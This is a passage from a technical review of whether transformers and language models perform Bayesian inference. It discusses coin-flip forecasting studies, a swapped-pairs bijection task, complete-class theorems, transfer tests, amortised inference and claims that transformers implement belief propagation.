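They also used activation patching on pairs of prompts with different outcome counts, copying a small learned part of the activations from one prompt to the other. At layer 24, this restored 88 percent of the difference between the two predictions, while copying a random part of the same size restored none. This is better evidence than the Pythia-410M ablation that a production model uses what a probe can decode. But Qwen is using a count here, which both Bayesian inference and plain frequency counting need.

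Order sensitivity raises loss more in some settings than in others. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, averaging over 16 orderings of the worked examples lowered Qwen2.5-7B's loss by only 0.002. On questions with several unordered pieces of evidence, averaging lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token for a post-trained Qwen model and by 0.010 for a Llama model.

In the revision, Chlon and colleagues accept that transformers are not, in general, exact exchangeable predictors, but maintain that they predict nearly as well as a Bayesian would. This claim is weaker than the one Falck and colleagues tested, and it doesn't answer their main result. Falck and colleagues shuffled the observed data before each continuation, so their martingale statistics already averaged over the order of the observations, and they still found the violations.

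### Wrong priors and short memories

Researchers can also compare a model's forecasts of coin flips directly with a reference calculation, as long as they allow for an unknown prior. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, asked open models to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. Models without instruction tuning changed their forecasts little when told that the coin was biased, and still gave heads a probability of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated bias was extreme.

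Examples worked better than descriptions. Three tosses in the prompt improved the forecasts considerably, and more improved them further. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models start from a poor prior but update it in a broadly Bayesian way.

Their measurements suggest that the updating is also at fault. They showed models 100 tosses, the first 50 from a coin with a bias of 0.75 and the rest from one with a bias of 0.25. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a single coin did not fit the models' forecasts well. The fit was much better when they multiplied the old counts by a factor γ before adding each toss. The forecaster who halves her counts uses γ = 0.5. In the long run, the weights on all past tosses add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a measure of memory.

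| Model | Best-fitting γ | Memory (tosses) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |

With a memory of 1.5 tosses, the latest toss alone accounts for two-thirds of the weight in the forecast, although Gupta and colleagues describe the discount on earlier tosses as slight. Instruction tuning shortened the memory of Llama and Gemma but lengthened Mistral's.

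Forgetting can be consistent with Bayesian inference, since the coin changed halfway through and a Bayesian who expected changes would also discount old tosses. An experiment with a switch can't show whether the models would forget as quickly with a fixed coin. In the fixed-coin experiments, however, even 100 tosses did not bring Llama 3.1 fully to the right forecast, although a poor prior should matter little by then. For example, a model that starts out expecting 70 percent heads, with a confidence worth ten tosses, should expect 24.5 percent after seeing 20 heads in 100 tosses.

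A short memory might also explain why uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, because a longer list of tosses does little to reduce a model's uncertainty if it forgets the old ones. This is only a possibility, since the two groups tested different models.

Newer evidence also points to faulty updating. *BayesBench* (2026) includes a test that uses 100 tosses of coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and compares models' forecasts with correct updating from a uniform prior. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, and larger models separated the three coins more clearly. But smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently moved towards 0 or 1 when the correct answer was far from either. Correct updating would not produce such extreme forecasts, even from a poor prior, because the forecasts would approach the observed frequency as the tosses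 accumulated.

Coherence can also fail between separate judgments. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5 has broken the rules of probability, whatever the evidence. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024, cited by Gupta and colleagues) found that language models misjudge probabilities in much the same way as people. That result concerns the probabilities a model states as answers, not its token probabilities.

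### Choosing between kinds of rule

In July 2026, Dalal and colleagues tested five commercial models, all released before 2026, on their task with swapped pairs. The prompt described a function on the numbers 0 to 15 as a bijection, listed some input–output pairs, and then gave an earlier output as the next input. In half of the sequences, the function swapped pairs of numbers, so the correct answer was the input that had produced that output.

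| Model | Entropy error (bits) | Error in implied probability of swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.07 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Small transformer trained on the task | 0.011 | 0.004 |

The commercial models became more certain as pairs accumulated, and their implied probabilities moved in the right direction, although nobody had trained them on this task. Dalal and colleagues report a gap of about 55-fold between the best of these models and their own small transformer, based on GPT-4o's entropy error. Claude's entropy error was slightly lower, but its implied probability of swapped pairs was no better than a constant guess of one half.

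Dalal and colleagues call the gap directional rather than exact, partly because they had limited access to the models' probabilities. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most probable tokens, so they spread the remaining probability evenly over the other outputs. For Claude and Gemini, they had to estimate the whole distribution from 20 sampled answers, which makes a model look too certain. If 14 outputs are equally likely, the true entropy is 3.81 bits, but 20 samples give 3.25 bits on average, so even a perfect predictor would appear to be off by about half a bit.

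A more basic problem is that the prompt omits the prior used in the reference calculation, which assumes that half of all rules consist of swapped pairs. The small transformer could learn this proportion from its training data, but the commercial models were told only that the function was a bijection. Only about one in ten million bijections of 16 numbers consists entirely of swapped pairs. A Bayesian who took the prompt literally and considered all bijections equally likely would still think swapped pairs very improbable after several matching observations, and would score badly on this test. The gap therefore reflects a difference in priors as well as any failure to update. A prompt that described both kinds of rule and their frequencies would separate these two effects.

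Asking the models to reason step by step did not help. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave the right answer 9, 6 and 7.5 percent of the time, respectively. Guessing among all 16 numbers would succeed 6.25 percent of the time. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most probable next token was right 21.4 percent of the time. The model's written reasoning correctly ruled out outputs that had already been used but missed the swaps. Dalal and colleagues used a single prompt template and small samples for this test, and none of these models was built mainly for long reasoning, so the result may not hold for current models.

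## The dispute over what counts as Bayesian computation

The case that a network computes Bayesian posteriors usually rests on the premises that its outputs match the correct posterior predictive and that only a Bayesian computation would produce such a match. The controlled experiments support the first premise, at least approximately, on several tasks. The second needs a separate argument, because a match is evidence about mechanism only if other mechanisms would not have produced it.

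### Other ways to produce a match

Dalal and colleagues describe their experiments as a test of a network's "internal posteriors", but they calculate the posterior they report for each kind of rule from an output probability. If the network gives probability p to the output that a rotation would produce, and m outputs are still unused, the implied probability of a rotation is (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m). With p = 0.942 and m = 14, this is 0.938, and it would be the same for a lookup table that stored 0.942 for that output.

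In the task with swapped pairs, symbols returned on a fixed schedule, so a network could match the posterior without comparing the two kinds of rule. It could store one frequency per position and check whether anything has broken the pattern. If nothing has, the correct probability that a returning symbol completes a swap is 0.58 at the third pair and 0.97 at the sixth, which are also the frequencies with which swaps occur at these points in training.

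Dalal and colleagues suggest that a single attention head may find the earlier pair and retrieve its input, but they leave the search for this head to future work. Such a head would explain how the network identifies the candidate answer, but not where the 0.58 comes from.

They also anticipate the objection that the network is "just counting constraints", and reply that Bayesian model selection amounts to counting. The arithmetic is right. After two new pairs, 1 in 195 of the swapping rules still fits the data, compared with 1 in 240 of all bijections, so the odds are 240/195, or 1.23 to 1, in favour of swapping. But this shows only that counting the right things would be Bayesian, and a network that has memorised 0.58 has not counted rules of either kind.

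Researchers on human perception faced this problem earlier. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that near-ideal performance is a necessary but weak test. They describe a process that combines perceptual cues almost optimally but bears little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory. According to Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, that process learns from feedback, in effect building a separate lookup table for each combination of prior and noise level. Schutt, Yoo and colleagues (2023) caution that the success of optimal-observer models does not imply that people perform full Bayesian computation.

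So the second premise is false as a general rule, but it can hold for a particular experiment if the researchers have ruled out the plausible alternatives.

### Three standards for the word "Bayesian"

Cognitive scientists have disagreed about what a Bayesian model of the mind claims. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, objected that many such models were barely constrained by evidence about mental processes or by measurements of the environment. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, added that modellers could adjust priors, likelihoods and utilities until almost any behaviour looked optimal. Griffiths and colleagues replied that the critics had mischaracterised the models' purpose. A Bayesian model can describe a problem and its ideal solution without specifying the mechanism.

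Neural-network researchers now have the same disagreement. Few say which standard they apply, but their choice of tests implies one.

By the most permissive standard, a network does Bayesian inference if it computes the right function, whatever its mechanism. Dalal and colleagues come closest to this standard, since they describe a close match in outputs as genuine Bayesian model selection without examining the mechanism. A good argument for the standard is that we say a pocket calculator adds, however its circuits work. Anyone who only needs the network's predictions has no reason to ask for more. But a function is defined over a range of inputs, and experiments cover only part of it. The lookup table for coin tosses also computes the right function, up to ten tosses. A defender of this standard should therefore want matches on inputs unlike the training data, such as longer sequences or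 relabelled symbols.

A stricter standard requires the network to hold a prior, likelihood or posterior as a separate component and to combine these components. Orhan and Ma report the argument that, in a truly Bayesian system, each component must mean something on its own, so that one likelihood could replace another without spoiling the result. The closest test of this kind on a trained transformer is Mohammadpour and Franke's experiment, in which changing a belief inside a network changed two predictions together.

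This standard can't require an explicit integral, since a statistician who uses Laplace's formula, (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), doesn't compute one. The constants 1 and 2 encode her prior. For the bag with the Beta(3,3) prior, she only has to change the formula to (heads + 3) / (tosses + 6). The standard depends on whether the prior can change while the rest of the calculation stays the same. A network might have learned the same formula in a form that doesn't allow the prior to be changed separately.

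The third view treats "Bayesian" as a useful summary of behaviour, with no claim about mechanism. This is ordinary practice in perception research. *Bayesian Perception*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, places most Bayesian models at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, which describes the problem a system solves rather than its algorithm. It adds that when performance is close to optimal, it is tempting to read the model as a description of the algorithm too. In work on neural networks, Wurgaft and colleagues' formula fits this view because it predicts outputs without access to the weights. So does Chlon and colleagues' revised claim that language models predict nearly as well as a Bayesian would.

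A Bayesian summary of a network's behaviour is useful if it predicts new behaviour. But it gives little reason to expect the network to behave in a Bayesian way on inputs outside the range the summary was fitted to, whereas a network with separate, reusable components should keep working when one of them changes.

### When almost any rule is Bayesian

A further problem for both of the less demanding standards is that a rule can be Bayesian under some prior without making much use of evidence. Suppose someone has one of two coins. Coin A lands heads 80 percent of the time and coin B 20 percent. She tosses it once and has to name the coin. She could follow any of four simple rules.

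| Rule | Right if it is A | Right if it is B | Best if the prior probability of A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say A | 100% | 0% | 0.8 or more |
| Always say B | 0% | 100% | 0.2 or less |
| Say A after heads, B after tails | 80% | 80% | between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Say B after heads, A after tails | 20% | 20% | never |

The last rule is dominated, meaning that another rule does at least as well whichever coin it is, and better for at least one of them. The other three are undominated, or admissible, and each is the best choice under some prior. Someone who ignores the toss and always says "A" therefore behaves exactly like a Bayesian who was at least 80 percent sure of A before the toss.

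This is an instance of a complete-class theorem. Maloney (2000), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Biological Vision*, explains it geometrically for a finite number of states, observations and actions. Each rule is plotted as a point, with its success when the coin is A on one axis and when the coin is B on the other. Choosing between rules at random fills in the area between the points. The admissible rules lie along the upper-right edge of that area. Because this edge never curves inwards, a straight line can touch it at any admissible rule without cutting through the area. The slope of that line corresponds to a prior under which no other rule does better. Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, work through a similar example, detecting a faint signal, in which the admissible rules are exactly the Bayesian rules.

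With infinitely many states, the theorem needs extra conditions, and some admissible rules are only limits of Bayesian ones. For example, suppose an instrument measures a quantity with Gaussian noise, and someone uses each reading as the estimate. A Bayesian with a Gaussian prior would always move the estimate from the reading towards the prior mean. This shift approaches zero as the prior gets wider, but no proper prior removes it.

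The theorem makes it very easy for a network to qualify as "Bayesian under some prior." For example, a network that gives heads a probability of 1/2 after any sequence of tosses is Bayesian under a prior that assigns probability 1 to the coin being fair. The remedy is again to fix the prior in advance, as the controlled experiments do through the training distribution, or to test for coherence when the prior is unknown.

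Fixing the prior on one task and keeping it on the next also works. Suppose the person who always says "A" now gets ten tosses. To keep saying "A" after ten tails, she would need prior odds of more than a million to one in favor of "A". If her prior was 0.9, she should still say "A" after one tail but switch to "B" after two.

Researchers can also adjust likelihoods after seeing the results. Maloney and Zhang describe an experiment by Körding and Wolpert in which people reached for a target while a cloud of dots gave them a rough idea of where their hand was. People relied less on the cloud when it was more spread out, as a Bayesian would. But to fit the results, the model had to assume that people took the two noise levels to be 0.67 and 0.8 cm, when they were actually 1 and 2 cm. People may have made that mistake, but a model that can be adjusted this way can fit many kinds of behaviour.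 In *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, Stengård and van den Berg (2019) tried to limit this flexibility in a visual search task, and found that people's performance fell 18.1 percent short of optimal on average.

### The transfer test

Maloney and Mamassian propose a harder test, which they call a transfer criterion. A Bayesian who has learned a prior in one situation and a noise level in another should be able to combine them without first practicing the combination.

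Suppose a target is hidden somewhere along a line. Its position comes from a Gaussian prior centred on 0, and a noisy cue indicates where it is. The best estimate is the cue's reading multiplied by

weight on the cue = prior variance / (prior variance + cue variance)

This is called precision weighting because each source is weighted in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The learner practises three combinations of prior and cue with feedback and is then given a fourth.

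| Prior variance | Cue variance | Practised? | Correct weight on the cue | Best estimate if the cue reads 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4 | Yes | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 1 | Yes | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 9 | 4 | No | 0.69 | 6.9 |

A lookup rule that stores one weight for each combination of prior and cue is correct on the first three rows but has no entry for the fourth. Reusing the weight for the same prior gives 9, and reusing the weight for the same cue gives 2. Precision weighting gives 6.9 on the first trial.

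The test has to measure the learner's weight on the cue as well as its average squared error. A learner might notice that the noisier cue lowered the weight by 0.3 under the narrow prior, subtract the same amount under the wide prior, and arrive at 0.6. Its average squared error would be 2.88, which would be easy to mistake for the best possible 2.77 in noisy data. Even the lookup rule that answers 9 has an error of only 3.33.

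A learner could also pass by a different shortcut, storing one number for each prior and one for each cue and dividing them to set the relative weights. This would work because the ratio of the weight on the cue to the weight on the prior is always the prior variance divided by the cue variance. But to get the practised combinations right, the stored numbers must equal the variances up to a common factor, so a learner that passes this way does have separate components for the prior and the cue.

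Experiments on people have given mixed results. Kiryakova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants practised with one prior and two noise levels for 400 trials, then with a second prior and only one of the noise levels for 200 trials. When the other noise level returned, now without feedback, participants immediately weighted it differently from before, as they should have.

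Kiryakova and colleagues made the task harder by using two priors at once and introducing a new, noisier cue after 900 trials. The cue was the average position of eight dots. By the formula above, the weight on the cue should have fallen from 0.47 for the medium cue to 0.18 for the new one under the narrow prior, and from 0.85 to 0.58 under the wide prior. Participants did not lower it significantly. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that the priors differed in spread. These participants relied less on the new cue, but still far more than they should have. The weights were also too high in a third experiment, where all the cues were present from the start, so failure to transfer can't fully explain the result. *Are we really Bayesian?* also reports sub-optimal transfer in people.

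Orhan and Ma describe their tests on unfamiliar levels of reliability as a limited form of the transfer test, and report good generalisation on all their main tasks. In the most extreme case, a network learned to sort objects into two categories from signals at a single, high level of reliability. It was then tested at six lower levels, where the best boundary between the categories is different because the signals are noisier. But random variation in the training signals would have given it some experience of weaker evidence. The test was also limited because only the reliability changed. A full version would also train networks on several priors and withhold some combinations of prior and reliability.

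The test is also harder to interpret for networks, because they can train on far more combinations than a person could. After a network has trained on hundreds of pairs of variances, a new pair lies between familiar ones, and the network could get close to the right weight by interpolation. Success after three combinations, as in the table, would be much better evidence of separate components than success after three hundred. Failure does not rule out Bayesian inference either, since a learner that used the right method but misestimated the noise would also give the wrong weight.

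### Amortised inference

Amortised inference, which moves the work of inference into training, falls between a lookup table and an explicit calculation. An amortised network can give good answers for evidence that was not in its training data, which a table cannot do. But its prior may be so built into its weights that, unlike in an explicit calculation, only retraining can change it.

The gap between this and the strict standard depends on the network's input. Consider three networks that predict coin tosses. The first trains on coins from a single bag, so it only has to learn how predictions depend on the tosses. The second trains on coins from many bags, and each sequence starts with the bag's Beta parameters, a and b. The best prediction for the probability of heads is then (a + heads) / (a + b + tosses), so the network also has to learn how predictions depend on the prior. The third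 learns to update a running belief one toss at a time, and repeats the same step for each new toss.

All three networks are amortised, since none of them works out Bayes' rule afresh for each coin. If the first is given coins from a new bag, it keeps using its old prior. An experimenter can run the transfer test on the second by withholding some combinations of prior and tosses from training. The third should keep working on longer sequences. So "amortised" describes when the computation was done, not how much of the structure of Bayes' rule the network has kept.

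If matching outputs are enough, all three networks count as Bayesian on the inputs they handle correctly. The first would fail the strict standard unless its prior turned out to be a separate part that an experimenter could replace. The prior-data fitted networks that statisticians use in practice belong to this family. Their users mostly need accurate predictions, so it matters little to them which standard is right, as long as new datasets resemble the artificial ones used in training.

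### What a transformer could compute

Even if a transformer can carry out a Bayesian algorithm, and gives Bayesian answers after training, it may not be running that algorithm. Bowers and Davis objected to a similar argument in neuroscience, where mathematical work had shown how neurons could compute in a Bayesian way, but there was little evidence that they do.

A proof that a transformer can implement an algorithm identifies one suitable setting of the weights. It does not imply that training, which starts from different weights and follows the gradient of the loss, will reach that setting. Training may instead reach another setting that gives the same answers on the training data, or stop at a worse solution. In Dalal and colleagues' renaming experiments, transformers learned the translation and the arithmetic separately. A deep enough transformer could do one after the other, so suitable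 weights exist, but training did not reach them.

Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, makes much stronger claims. They concern belief propagation, an algorithm in which related yes-or-no propositions repeatedly update their probabilities using messages from their neighbours. It gives exact posteriors when the connections form no loops. Coppola studies transformers whose feed-forward layers use sigmoids, and writes the combination of two messages m₀ and m₁ as

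new belief = σ(w₀ logit(m₀) + w₁ logit(m₁) + b)

where σ is the sigmoid and logit(m) is the log-odds of m. With w₀ = w₁ = 1 and b = 0, this is Bayes' rule for two independent pieces of evidence, starting from even odds. Messages of 0.8 and 0.7 combine to give 0.90.

One of Coppola's theorems constructs weights that carry out exact belief propagation, which again shows what is possible. According to another, every sigmoid transformer performs a weighted form of belief propagation, even with random weights. With weights of 0.3 and −0.5 and a b of 0.2, the same two messages give a belief of 0.55, although both favoured the proposition and together should have made it more probable. If that also counts as belief propagation, the description does not distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. The theorem uses the network's weights to define the problem the network is supposed to be solving,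 which is like choosing a prior after the fact.

Coppola's third claim is that a sigmoid transformer that gives exact posteriors for all inputs must have the weights of belief propagation. This would supply the missing premise, because a perfect match would then reveal the mechanism. The claim is easy to verify for the formula above. If both messages are 0.5, the answer must be 0.5, so b must be 0. If only m₁ is 0.5, the answer must be m₀, so w₀ must be 1, and the same reasoning gives w₁ = 1. But the formula already assumes that the layer receives probabilities and converts them to log-odds. The inputs to a general feed-forward layer need not be probabilities, and the dispute is over whether they are.

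Coppola reports that a proof checker verified the theorems. This confirms that the theorems follow from their definitions, but it doesn't show that the definitions fit ordinary transformers. Coppola also trained transformers from scratch and found that they matched the exact posteriors to three decimal places on new problems, which is evidence that training can find the right function on those problems. But the uniqueness theorem requires exact answers on every input, and many settings of the weights could match the posterior to three decimal places on the tested inputs.
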